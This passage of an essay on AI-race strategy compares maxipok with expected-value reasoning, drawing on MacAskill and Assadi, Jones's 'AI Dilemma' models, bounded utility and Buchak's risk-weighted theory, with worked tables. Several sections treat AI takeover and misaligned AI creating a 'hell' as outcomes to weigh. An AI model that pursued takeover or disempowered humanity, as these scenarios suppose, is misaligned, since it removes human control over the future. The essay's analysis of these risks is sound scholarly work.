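Dichotomy would also make the exact bar for an acceptable outcome matter much less. If no rival's world could be worth between 10% and 90% of the preferred one, bars at 30% and 70% would sort every future the same way. Maxipok would then agree with expected value whenever the chooser knew which cluster a rival's world was in, as long as racing added at least 4 percentage points to the preferred side's chance of winning and the other numbers in the running example stayed the same.

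### Existential impact and trajectory impact

Maxipok takes into account an action's effect on the chance of existential catastrophe (its existential impact), but not its effect on how good the future is if there is no such catastrophe (its trajectory impact). MacAskill and Assadi measure both against a baseline of wasting one's available time or money, but for the AI race the natural baseline is restraint.

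At v = 0.5, a future without catastrophe is worth 0.75 on average under restraint and 0.85 under racing. Racing lowers the chance of reaching such a future from 90% to 85%. The existential impact of racing is therefore −0.05 × 0.75 = −0.0375, and its trajectory impact is 0.85 × 0.10 = +0.085. Overall, racing beats restraint by 0.0475. Maxipok counts only the existential impact, so it favors restraint, even though the trajectory impact is more than twice as large.

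| v | Existential impact of racing | Trajectory impact of racing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.025 | +0.17 | +0.145 |
| 0.5 | −0.0375 | +0.085 | +0.0475 |
| 0.8 | −0.045 | +0.034 | −0.011 |
| 1 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

In the top row, the rival's world is worth nothing, which is itself an existential catastrophe. If we count it as one, the whole +0.145 becomes existential impact. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and value and still disagree about whether racing reduces existential risk, because they classify that world differently.

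### Strong World Government

MacAskill and Assadi's main example of maxipok doing harm is a case called Strong World Government. In this hypothetical, advanced bioweapons let small terrorist groups kill everyone on Earth. If the world's governments form a strong world government, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0%. But that government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would make civilization 5% less valuable at all future times.

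Following maxipok would mean forming the world government. If the future without it is worth 1, the existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, for a net loss of 0.04. The government would be worth forming only if it reduced extinction risk by more than 5 percentage points.

If Dichotomy is true, a case like this, with a lasting loss of exactly 5%, could not arise. A civilization under this government would have to end up either near the best possible state or near worthlessness, which is a strong claim to make about a somewhat more authoritarian world.

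Like the world government, restraint makes catastrophe less likely but worsens the expected winner. The loss could be greater if restraint needed a strong authority to enforce it. Suppose that such an authority lowered the value of every future without catastrophe by 5%. Even at v = 1, where it makes no difference who wins, restraint would be worth only 0.855, compared with 0.85 for racing. Racing would be better whenever v was below about 0.97, up from 0.74. Under maxipok, the case for restraint would be as strong as before, provided that the rival's world counted as acceptable.

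### Do surviving societies converge?

Bostrom defended Dichotomy by suggesting that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track." MacAskill and Assadi take him to mean that any civilization good enough to achieve, for example, 1% of the possible value will go on to achieve about 90%. They compare this to a planet's gravity: an object that passes close enough falls into orbit or crashes, and any other object escapes.

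In the most extreme version of this view, nearly every surviving society ends up in much the same state. This could happen because people inevitably discover what is right and act on it, or because cultural evolution pushes every society towards a single form, which need not be good.

The essay's counterexample is an immortal dictator who holds all the power in the world. Cultural evolution would not constrain this person, so the future would depend on what they wanted. They might learn what is morally valuable and not care. If they suspected that learning it would change their mind, they could avoid hearing the arguments. Less dramatic futures could also fail to converge, because people may act on self-interest, follow a mistaken ideology, or find that earlier decisions prevent them from doing what they now think is right.

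The argument that very rich people will spend nearly everything on moral aims once they have satisfied their selfish desires is also meant to help here. MacAskill and Assadi add that competition is a problem for this argument. One person's wish to be the richest in the world levels off, because they have nothing more to gain once they are the richest. But if many people have that wish, each keeps needing more to outdo the others, and together they can absorb any amount of wealth. Rival states that each want to be the most powerful could do the same with the resources of a galaxy.

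If convergence did happen, v would be close to 1 for any rival decent enough to start on the right path, and restraint would be the better choice. But the case for racing usually rests on the assumption that the rival will use AI to lock in its own values and institutions, which would prevent them from improving. The prospect of convergence is therefore reassuring only if the rival leaves its future open.

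### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

Dichotomy could hold without convergence if the best use of matter and energy were vastly better than nearly every other use. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If happiness is all that matters, valorium might be the kind of computer that generates the most pleasure per joule. A civilization that made valorium would be enormously good, and almost any other would be close to worthless by comparison.

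This claim is called the Extremity of the Best. Roughly, it holds if the uses of resources that come within 10% of the best produce, on average, more than a thousand times as much value as the other beneficial uses that future societies are likely to choose.

The word "likely" is important. Nearly all *possible* arrangements of matter are worthless, but this is weak evidence about which arrangements people will choose. The essay points out that nearly all arrangements of matter also fail to produce a working car, yet General Motors makes cars.

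The evidence about human happiness is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described the seconds of bliss before his epileptic seizures in similar terms. In one survey, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasure does too. Both could be true if pleasure levels off within each kind of experience but some kinds are far better than others. For example, holding your newborn child might be vastly better than eating ice cream, while holding newborn twins is less than twice as good as holding one baby.

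MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between a guarantee and a gamble. The guarantee is ten years that are continuously as good as the best experiences of your life. The gamble is a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience any mind could have, and a 99.9% chance of ten years that are neither good nor bad for you. Most people would probably take the guarantee, or at least hesitate, which suggests they don't think the best possible experience is over a thousand times better than the best they have known.

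But our imagination may be too limited. Evolution made terrible pain easier to produce than rapturous joy because a person can lose every chance of having descendants in a few minutes, but can't gain anything comparable in that time. Other kinds of minds might have joys as intense as our worst pains. MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic about the Extremity of the Best, and say that it is even harder to assess if things other than happiness matter.

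This claim makes v close to 0, which would favour racing, only if the preferred side would make valorium and the rival would not. Suppose instead that the preferred side has a 2% chance of finding and pursuing the best use of resources, the rival has a 1% chance, and all other outcomes have negligible value. Then v is 0.5, because v compares the rival's world with the preferred side's, not with the best possible future. Racing has the higher expected value, as before, but the future has only about a 1.4% chance of going well under either option. Someone who believed this should probably care more about raising the preferred side's 2% chance than about winning the race.

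The same goes for *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. Its title rejects what *Beyond Existential Risk* calls easy eutopia views, on which a near-best future is fairly easy to achieve. If near-best futures are hard to reach, both sides may miss them, and this alone tells us nothing about v. (The other way to defend an easy eutopia is to put a ceiling on how good the future can be, and a chooser who accepts a ceiling has other reasons to be cautious too.)

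### Several groups may share the future

Even if the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest, different groups may control different parts of the future. If a group that makes valorium controls 30% of the accessible universe and the others produce nothing of value, the future achieves 30% of what it could have. The share could be anything from 0 to 100%, which leaves no gap between the clusters. Individuals might also divide their wealth between selfish and moral aims. MacAskill and Assadi think this undermines Dichotomy whether or not good societies tend to converge, because some groups may never start on the path towards the best.

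The first division of space might be permanent if a group that holds a star system could defend it against a much stronger attacker. They find this plausible because the distances are enormous, targets light-years away are hard to hit, and defenders could put up clouds of dust and threaten to destroy whatever the attacker came for.

This would change what it means to win the AI race. Suppose the winner gets 70% of the resources and the loser 30%, and only the preferred side does anything valuable with its share. The rival's victory is then worth 0.3 and the preferred side's 0.7, so v is about 0.43 and racing is still better in the running example. If the loser gets more than about 43%, v rises above 0.74 and restraint is better. Racing for a slightly larger share is much harder to justify than racing to prevent total defeat, even if the chooser thinks the rival's society is worthless.

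Dividing the universe might also strengthen the case for maxipok. If thousands of independent groups settled space, their good and bad choices would tend to average out, and the total value might be hard for anyone to change. Surviving long enough to settle space would then be most of what mattered, and v would be close to 1. MacAskill and Assadi's argument is stronger if a few large blocs divide the universe, which is also easier to imagine for people who think in terms of a race between America and China.

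### Uncertainty fills in the middle

We don't know whether societies converge, how good the best uses of resources are, or who will control what. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this uncertainty itself counts against Dichotomy, because averaging a two-humped distribution with others that don't have two humps leaves a good deal of probability in the middle.

They notice that this argument is incomplete, because the futures at stake might be far more valuable if Dichotomy is true than if it is false. The possibility that it is true could then dominate the calculation even for someone who doubts it. Whether those futures would be more valuable depends on how one compares amounts of value across moral theories, and philosophers don't agree on how to do that.

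For the Extremity of the Best, some ways of making the comparison do give this result, but they also imply that the most extreme views always dominate. Suppose the best use of resources is probably ten times as good as typical ones, but might be a thousand times as good. If typical uses are worth the same on both views, the best use is worth a hundred times as much on the second, so that view dominates unless you consider it at least a hundred times less likely. But the best use might also be a hundred thousand times as good, or ten billion times, and we know so little that it's hard to justify cutting our confidence by a factor of a hundred at each step. The expected value of the best use would then exceed any finite number. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a sign that such comparisons give too much weight to theories that promise a huge upside.

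The point about averaging is sound, but a little probability in the middle doesn't make maxipok useless. Suppose the rival's world has some chance m of being half as good as the preferred one, and is otherwise equally likely to be just as good or worthless. Then v is 0.5 whatever m is, and racing has the higher expected value. If half as good counts as acceptable, maxipok also recommends racing until m reaches almost 50%. The two rules can therefore agree on this choice even when dichotomy is some way from true.

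### Do smaller changes last?

Maxipok might still be right without Dichotomy if nothing short of an existential catastrophe had lasting effects. The effects of wars, dictatorships and cultural changes might fade over millions of years. MacAskill and Assadi call this view persistence skepticism, and they point out that it supports the narrower rule of maximizing the chance that human-originating civilization survives. An AI takeover would not end civilization in this sense even if it killed every human, because the AI would carry on. The narrower rule would therefore give people little reason to work on alignment.

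It would have equally odd consequences for the race. The effects of the rival's victory would fade, so v would be close to 1, but most AI takeovers would no longer count as catastrophes, so e would be close to 0. The main reasons for racing and for restraint would both disappear. A supporter of restraint therefore can't dismiss the rival's victory as temporary on these grounds while still treating loss of control to AI as permanent.

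MacAskill and Assadi reject persistence skepticism. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, partly because an AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Digital agents can copy themselves exactly, store backups in many places, and reload an earlier version to check that their goals have not changed.

In an EA Forum comment, MacAskill goes further and says AI safety is about who guides the future, not whether there is one. He expects the human species to survive in most worlds where AI disempowers humanity, and AI to settle space in practically all of them. He puts the chance below 1% that an event by 2100 stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and above 50% that one meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilization. He admits the second figure should be somewhat lower for effects that anyone could predict. These are one philosopher's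 guesses, but if they are even roughly right, the race has three possible winners, including AI itself.

Assigning catastrophe a value of 0 is then a judgement that needs as much defence as v. If every catastrophe in the running example were an AI takeover, and the AI built a world worth 0.5, racing would be better at any v below about 0.87.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

On the EA Forum page *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objects that maxipok is a heuristic and so can't be false. Nobody expects a heuristic to always be right, so he would judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics the same people might have used. Before giving it up, he would want proof that better options exist and practical guidance for finding them. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi offer suggestions but don't show that people who pursued them would do better.

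This is a fair reply to Strong World Government, which shows only that maxipok can fail. It is less helpful for the race, because there we can compare expected values instead. That comparison requires an estimate of v, which partisans may set too low because they dislike the rival. But maxipok is open to the same bias, since partisans can declare the rival's victory an existential catastrophe.

Cotton-Barratt also finds MacAskill and Assadi's version of Dichotomy implausibly strong, and suggests a weaker one. He thinks most of the things we could lock in that would predictably move us away from the best outcomes would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had, and would therefore be existential catastrophes themselves. He allows for exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilization that uses its half well and one that does not.

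In the race, the weaker Dichotomy can favour either racing or caution. Suppose that a rival's victory leaves 10% of the value if it leads to a harmful lock-in, and otherwise turns out as well as the preferred side's. Racing then has the higher expected value if the chance of a harmful lock-in is above about 28%. The threshold under maxipok is about 26%, so maxipok and expected value hardly ever disagree. If the preferred side also has a 20% chance of locking in something harmful, racing has the higher expected value only if the rival's chance is above about 43%.

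A reader of the newsletter version, MacAskill and Assadi's *Against Maxipok*, complains that we don't know how to reduce existential risk, because slowing AI down might lower the risk or might let someone careless win the race. That is a serious problem for anyone deciding whether to race, but it is no reason to prefer expected value to maxipok, since applying either one requires knowing whether e is positive.

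There is also a political case for maxipok, because rival powers can agree on it. America and China both want to avoid extinction, but they are unlikely to agree on which values should shape the far future. Suppose that each side values its own victory at 1 and the other's at 0.5. If one side races, the existential impact is −0.0375 by both sides' values, but the trajectory impact is +0.085 for the side that races and −0.085 for the other. The added danger is the only part that is worse for both sides, so it is the obvious thing for them to negotiate about.

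An agreement could also cover what happens to the loser. MacAskill and Assadi suggest improving the future through, among other things, international agreements that give humanity more time before AGI and institutions that stop any single country or company from becoming predominant. So rejecting maxipok doesn't commit anyone to racing. Suppose restraint made possible a deal that guaranteed each side a tolerable place in the other's world, and racing ruled that deal out. The deal would only have to raise v from 0.5 to about 0.61 for restraint to have the higher expected value.

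## What if further improvements are worth less and less?

For someone who maximizes expected value, a world half as good as the preferred one counts for exactly half as much in a gamble. But most people would choose a decent life for certain over a coin toss between death and a life twice as good.

*Risk aversion* means preferring a safer prospect to a riskier one of equal or somewhat higher expected value. Economists usually explain it with a utility function, a curve that converts how good an outcome is into how much it counts when the chooser compares gambles. If the curve flattens as outcomes improve, the step from nothing to tolerable counts for more than an equally large step from tolerable to excellent. (A chooser can also be cautious by giving bad outcomes more weight than their probability, as in Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, but that is a separate idea.)

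### A flatter curve in the running example

Suppose that utility equals value raised to a power *a* between 0 and 1. Catastrophe stays at 0 and the preferred side's victory stays at 1, because raising 0 or 1 to such a power changes nothing. The curve moves only the rival's victory, and it moves it up. At v = 0.5:

| Power a | Utility of the rival's victory | Restraint | Racing | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
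| 1 (straight line) | 0.50 | 0.675 | 0.7225 | Racing |
| 1/2 (square root) | 0.71 | 0.768 | 0.775 | Racing |
| 1/3 (cube root) | 0.79 | 0.807 | 0.797 | Restraint |

The verdict changes when a is about 0.43.

A utility of 0.71 for the rival's world means that the chooser would swap it for a gamble between the preferred world and catastrophe only if the preferred world had at least a 71% chance. With racing, that chance is about 74%, the share of prevented rival victories that become wins for the preferred side. The chooser with the square-root curve therefore accepts the gamble, while the one with the cube-root curve requires at least 79% and refuses.

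How much the curve has to bend depends on v. At v = 0.7, any power a below about 0.83 favours restraint. At v = 0.1, a has to be below 0.13, which means treating a world with a tenth of the value as nearly three-quarters as good. As a approaches 0, every positive v counts for nearly 1 and only catastrophe still counts as bad. This is maxipok with the bar for an acceptable outcome set just above worthlessness, and it is as risk-averse as this kind of curve allows.

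The shape of the curve makes no difference to someone who thinks the rival's world is equally likely to be worthless or as good as the preferred one. That prospect has a utility of 0.5 under any curve running from 0 to 1, so racing is still the better choice. If Dichotomy is true, diminishing value can't make restraint better, because it raises the utility only of middling worlds, and there are none.

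Applying the curve twice would also be a mistake. Someone who chose v = 0.5 by asking which gambles they would accept has already included their caution in that number, and should race. The curve applies when 0.5 measures something else, such as half as much happiness.

### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones studied the same kind of curve in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. He weighs economic growth against extinction and does not compare one winner with another. In his model, a single planner decides for everyone and faces no rival.

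In the simplest version, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year while it runs, but each year of running it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. The planner chooses how long to run it. As people get richer they have more to lose, and another 10% adds less to their lives. Jones tracks this through the value of a year of life, which in the United States today is about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running AI for longer is worthwhile as long as

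growth rate > annual risk × value of a year of life (in years of consumption)

With 10% growth and 1% risk, the planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

How soon this happens depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how sharply the curve bends. A coefficient of 0 gives a straight line. At 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. At 2, utility has a ceiling, and every doubling halves the remaining distance to it.

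With log utility, the planner stops after 40 years, with consumption up 55-fold and a total extinction risk of 33%. With a coefficient of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. Jones calls his annual risks "completely made up", and the log result is sensitive to them. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never switches the AI on, because 2% times six is more than 10%.

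In a richer version, the planner makes a single choice between ordinary 2% growth and an AI that brings a one-off risk of extinction. These are the highest risks that Jones's planner would accept:

| Coefficient | AI gives 10% growth | AI gives infinite consumption at once | AI gives 10% growth and doubles lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
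| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

A ceiling on utility explains the strange-looking results in the middle column. With a coefficient of 2 and the utility of death set at zero, Jones's figures give life at today's American living standards a utility of 6 and life with infinite wealth a utility of 7. People at those living standards already have six-sevenths of the maximum utility, so they should not risk much for the rest.

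Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find an even sharper change. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate (the annual rate at which they mark down future welfare), their planner accepts a 45% risk of immediate extinction under log utility, but only 0.28% with a coefficient of 1.5. (They write 0.0028% in the text, but their table lists the probability as 0.0028.) Jones's planner accepts more risk than that even at a coefficient of 3. The difference comes mostly from how close to the ceiling each model puts people now. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the subsistence minimum, which at a coefficient of 1.5 puts utility 99.5% of the way to the ceiling.

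So how cautious to be depends as much on the starting point as on the coefficient. Growiec and Prettner warn that this curve may be the wrong tool. Economists estimate it partly from how individuals spread their spending over time, and nobody knows whether it is relevant to how much extinction risk humanity should accept. They also suspect that the political leaders and chief executives who will decide have unusually little fear of that risk.

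### Longer lives

In Jones's table, when the risk-aversion coefficient is 2 or 3, doubling lifespans from 100 to 200 years has a far larger effect than making everyone infinitely rich. The ceiling on the value of consumption doesn't limit the value of extra years of life, which are, as he puts it, "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both concern how many years people live.

Caring more about the future makes this effect stronger. Suppose AI brings infinite consumption and the coefficient is 2. When Jones discounts the future much less, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, because extinction destroys more. But if lifespans double, it rises from 30% to 91%. This is partly because his model holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones finds that a utilitarian would still accept up to a 50% risk of extinction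 to double lifespans if the same number of people were born each year and nobody discounted the future, because the number of people alive at any time would then double.

That reasoning assumes that twice as many people are twice as good. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) relaxes this assumption. When AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk is 52% if every additional person counts equally, 36% if value rises with the logarithm of population, and 8% if the value of each additional person falls off faster still. A planner who is very cautious about wealth may therefore still accept large risks for the sake of a larger population.

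In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people who are already alive and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, even when additional years of life have diminishing value.

Longer lives are a strong reason to want advanced AI at some point, but a weak reason to care who builds it. If either winner would cure cancer and slow ageing, people would benefit whoever won. These benefits are a reason to race only if the rival would withhold them, or if many people would die because restraint delayed the cures.

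### Slower gains and time to prepare

Jones's simple model compares growth under AI with no growth. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma*, posted on the EA Forum, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year when AI is switched off. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth under AI and a 1% annual risk, the optimal length of time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15. The total risk the planner accepts falls from about 31% to 14%.

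Houlden also lets the planner pause first to make AI safer, which is closer to restraint in the race. He assumes that AI would bring 30% growth and that a six-month pause would cut the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause improves welfare only if the utility curve is fairly straight and the planner either discounts the future very little or gets the larger cut in risk.

A more risk-averse planner gains less from a pause because they would run the AI for only a few years anyway. Over so short a period, a small cut in the annual risk prevents little, while the pause still delays the benefits. A pause that improved safety more could be worthwhile. Houlden's original calculations of the ideal length of a pause often gave zero, but in August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had caused it to return local optima. With the corrected code, some pause is best in certain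 cases, so the original zeros are unreliable.

Jones's later paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations count for nothing. An early draft compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

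If money can make AI safer, e depends partly on how much is spent on safety. Halving the risk added by racing, from 5 percentage points to 2.5, would raise the threshold in the running example from 0.74 to 0.87, so even the chooser with the cube-root curve would race.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a reason to expect less from AI-driven growth. Tasks that nobody has automated yet hold an economy back, so the large gains may come slowly. But an economy that depends on its weakest parts is also easy to disrupt, and an AI that is superhuman only at writing software might already be enough for someone to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

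### From growth to winners

Jones's cutoffs can't be used as limits on e. His planner can avoid all risk from AI by refusing it. In the choice between racing and restraint, catastrophe is possible either way, and the benefit of racing is a better winner. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) replaces the single planner with competing firms. In its model, firms in a large enough market race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value, so a careful planner's cutoff would not stop them.

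The benefit must still be something that matters a lot even when life is already good. Suppose the rival would leave everyone at today's American living standards, the preferred side would make everyone ten times richer, the two worlds are otherwise the same, and catastrophe means extinction. Under Jones's log utility, the two worlds are worth 6 and 8.3, so v is 0.72 and racing is slightly better. With a coefficient of 2, they are worth 6 and 6.9, so v is 0.87 and restraint is better by a clear margin. Even if the preferred side could make everyone infinitely rich, v would still be 0.86.

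A purely economic case for racing therefore fails at a coefficient of 2, at least with the running example's probabilities. But supporters of racing mostly fear repression, and wealth does little to protect people from that. If repression halved the worth of every year of life in the rival's world, v would fall from 0.87 to 0.43 and racing would again be the better choice. Anyone applying an economist's curve to this decision therefore needs to check which of the rival's faults it shrinks.

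### Is there a ceiling on how good the future can be?

Jones puts a ceiling on how good one person's life can be at any moment. A philosopher can also put one on the value of the whole future. *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses this as another way to defend Dichotomy: if the ceiling is low enough, nearly every future in which humanity flourishes will be close to it. The essay's main example is bounded total utilitarianism, on which

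value of the future = f(total wellbeing)

where f always rises but never passes some upper limit.

MacAskill and Assadi motivate the view with a case they call Common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that does not harm others, and can choose among many cultures to live in. People settle conflicts by bargaining instead of war, the Earth is a natural paradise again, and animals hardly suffer. MacAskill and Assadi consider giving up this future for a 0.1% chance of an even better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Their intuition is that no future could be good enough to justify the gamble.

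A ceiling on value also helps with the St Petersburg game, an old puzzle about gambling. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, so a person who maximizes it should pay any price to play. If value has an upper limit, so does the worth of a tiny chance of an enormous prize.

Whether a ceiling favours restraint depends on how close the preferred side would get to it. Take f(x) = x/(1 + x), where a total wellbeing of 1 is halfway to the ceiling, and suppose the rival's world would contain half as much wellbeing as the preferred side's.

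| Total wellbeing if the preferred side wins | Value of the rival's world relative to the preferred one | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | Racing |
| 1 | 0.67 | Racing |
| 4 | 0.83 | Restraint |
| 10 | 0.92 | Restraint |

The verdict changes at a total of about 1.9, when the preferred world is roughly two-thirds of the way to the ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi point out that only a narrow range of ceilings would support Dichotomy. The ceiling has to be low enough for most surviving futures to get near it, but high enough that today's world is not already there. If today's world were already there, there would be no vast future value to protect.

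A low ceiling would also make winning outright less important. Without one, v was about 0.43 in the earlier case where the winner gets 70% of the accessible universe and only the preferred side uses its share well. With the curve above, and enough resources to produce a total wellbeing of 10 if all of them went to good use, a 70% share for the preferred side is worth 0.875 and a 30% share is worth 0.75. That puts v at about 0.86, so restraint is better. But this assumes that the rival merely wastes its share. If it used the resources to create suffering, the total could easily be negative.

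### Should the verdict depend on aliens?

On a bounded view, where f flattens as total wellbeing rises, what we should do today depends on how much wellbeing there is everywhere else, including in ancient societies and in alien civilizations we will never meet. Philosophers say that such a view violates separability, and MacAskill and Assadi find this dependence absurd.

The running example gives a strange result. Suppose the preferred side's victory would produce a total wellbeing of 4 and the rival's a total of 2. The rival's world then counts for 0.83, and restraint is better. But if distant aliens have a total wellbeing of 100 whatever happens on Earth, the rival's world counts for only 0.51, and racing is better. Even an alien total of 1.2 is enough to make racing better.

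If the rest of the universe is large, humanity can change the total only slightly, and any short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight. MacAskill and Assadi therefore conclude that someone with a bounded view would in practice act much like someone with an unbounded one. The caution that a ceiling seemed to justify would then disappear.

This objection is serious, but it does not hold for every bounded curve. It holds only if humanity's contribution is small compared with the distance over which the curve bends, and a large background does not guarantee that. With the hyperbolic tangent, which *Beyond Existential Risk* gives as an example, the same aliens would leave the rival's world at 0.98, and restraint would remain far ahead. Anyone who relies on a ceiling therefore has to defend a particular shape for the curve, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle which shape is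 right.

### A ceiling without a floor

Diminishing value is much less plausible for bad worlds. MacAskill and Assadi imagine Common-sense Infernotopia, in which someone has used all the resources of the solar system to keep a huge number of beings alive for a very long time in excruciating pain. Ten times as many beings in agony seems many times worse, perhaps ten times worse, even though a utopia with ten times the population may not be anything like ten times better. If it is ten times worse, we should take a gamble that would either end this hell painlessly before it begins or make it ten times larger only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. It seems that adding enough victims could make such a world twice as bad, however bad it already is.

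If there is a limit to how good the future can be but not to how bad, risk aversion can favour racing. Suppose the rival's victory would almost always lead to a world as good as the preferred one, but might lead to a hell a hundred times as bad as the preferred world is good. If the preferred side would never create such a hell and catastrophe means painless extinction, racing is better if the rival's chance of creating one exceeds about 0.25%. So someone who worries mainly about the worst futures could race even while expecting the rival to govern well.

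On this view, the ratio could be far higher than a hundred to one. MacAskill and Assadi count roughly 10²² star systems within reach. If one happy solar system is already close to the upper limit on value, filling all the reachable systems with suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as utopia is good. Any chance of that above one in 10²² would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation, and promoting extinction might be one of the best things to do.

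That result should worry anyone who argues for racing by limiting how good outcomes can be but not how bad. Suppose each side has a 1% chance of creating a hell a thousand times as bad as utopia is good. The chooser has no reason to prefer either winner, yet racing still has the higher expected value, only because it is more likely to kill everyone.

The answer changes again if a misaligned AI could create a hell too. When hell is bad enough to outweigh everything else, the better option is whichever makes it less likely. As before, racing replaces four rival victories with about three victories for the preferred side and one catastrophe. Suppose the chance of hell is 1% under the rival, 0.5% under the preferred side and 3% after an AI takeover. The risk from that mixture is then about 1.14%, which is higher than the rival's 1%, so restraint is better. If the chance after an AI takeover is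 2% instead, the risk falls to about 0.88% and racing is better.

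## What if the worst outcomes get extra weight?

A flatter utility curve makes people cautious by shrinking the gap between good outcomes and very good ones. But someone can be cautious without thinking that further improvements are worth less. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory of rational choice that allows for this by letting people give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. Expected utility theory remains the prevailing view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts risk aversion as one of four major challenges to it, along with infinite value, incommensurable goods and imprecise probabilities.

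### The cautious birdwatcher

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains the theory with a birdwatcher called Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she will see 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has, and she thinks the two equally likely. The second reserve offers 50 species on average, so maximizing expected value means going there. Yet choosing the first seems perfectly rational. Diminishing value can't explain that choice, because the hundredth species is worth as much to her as the first.

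In Buchak's theory, *risk-weighted expected utility*, a function R describes the chooser's attitude to risk. It converts each probability into a weight, with R(0) = 0, R(1) = 1 and a continuous rise in between. To score an option, start with the value of its worst outcome. Then, for each better outcome, add the size of the improvement multiplied by R of the chance of doing at least that well. With three outcomes worth u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best:

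Score = u₁ + (u₂ − u₁)·R(chance of at least u₂) + (u₃ − u₂)·R(chance of u₃)

If R(x) = x, the score is the expected value. If R(x) = xᵏ with k above 1, the chooser is risk-averse and gives uncertain improvements less weight than their probability. Under x², for example, a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of 25%.

Sheila's risky reserve scores 100 × R(½), so she prefers the safe one if R(½) is below 0.49, which is true for any exponent above about 1.03. With an exponent of 1.5, the coin toss for 100 species is worth as much to her as about 35 species for certain, and with an exponent of 2 it is worth as much as 25.

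### Racing with risk weights

If v is between 0 and 1, catastrophe is the worst outcome and the score becomes

v·R(chance of at least v) + (1 − v)·R(chance of the best)

The chance of an outcome worth at least v is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is 90% under restraint and 85% under racing. The best outcome, the preferred side's victory, has a 45% chance under restraint and a 59.5% chance under racing. The first three columns of numbers or verdicts below use v = 0.5.

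| Risk function | Restraint | Racing | Better option | Racing is better if v is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.675 | 0.7225 | Racing | 0.74 |
| x² | 0.506 | 0.538 | Racing | 0.63 |
| x³ | 0.410 | 0.412 | Racing | 0.51 |
| x⁴ | 0.349 | 0.324 | Restraint | 0.39 |

Restraint becomes the better choice only when the exponent exceeds about 3.1. Someone that cautious would value Sheila's coin toss for 100 species only as much as a guarantee of about 12.

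So much caution is necessary because racing changes two probabilities, and risk aversion affects them differently. The function x² is steepest near certainty. Racing lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 90% to 85%, and those 5 points count as 8.75. It also raises the chance of the best outcome from 45% to 59.5%, but this change is in the middle of the scale, so those 14.5 points count as about 15.2. The weighting increases the loss by three-quarters and hardly changes the gain, but the gain started almost three times as large.

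When the numbers are less favourable to racing, mild risk aversion is enough to favour restraint. If racing adds 10 points of risk instead of 5, expected value still narrowly favours it at v = 0.5, but any exponent above about 1.2 favours restraint. If racing instead raises the preferred side's chance of winning by only 10 points, restraint is favoured once the exponent passes about 1.3. The degree of risk aversion therefore matters a good deal to anyone who thinks racing is a close call on expected value.

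Under the theory, people are also especially reluctant to give up a certainty. Suppose someone must choose between a certain rival victory, worth 0.5, and a gamble with a 74% chance of the preferred world and a 26% chance of catastrophe. With an exponent of 2.5, they refuse the gamble. But they do race in the running example, even though racing replaces rival victories with the other two outcomes at the same odds. Catastrophe is already possible under restraint in that example, so they have no certainty to give up.

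As with the flatter curve, the chooser's caution must be counted only once. Someone with the risk function x² who would swap the rival's world for an even chance of the preferred world or catastrophe has a v of 0.25. Using 0.5 in the formula would exaggerate the case for restraint.

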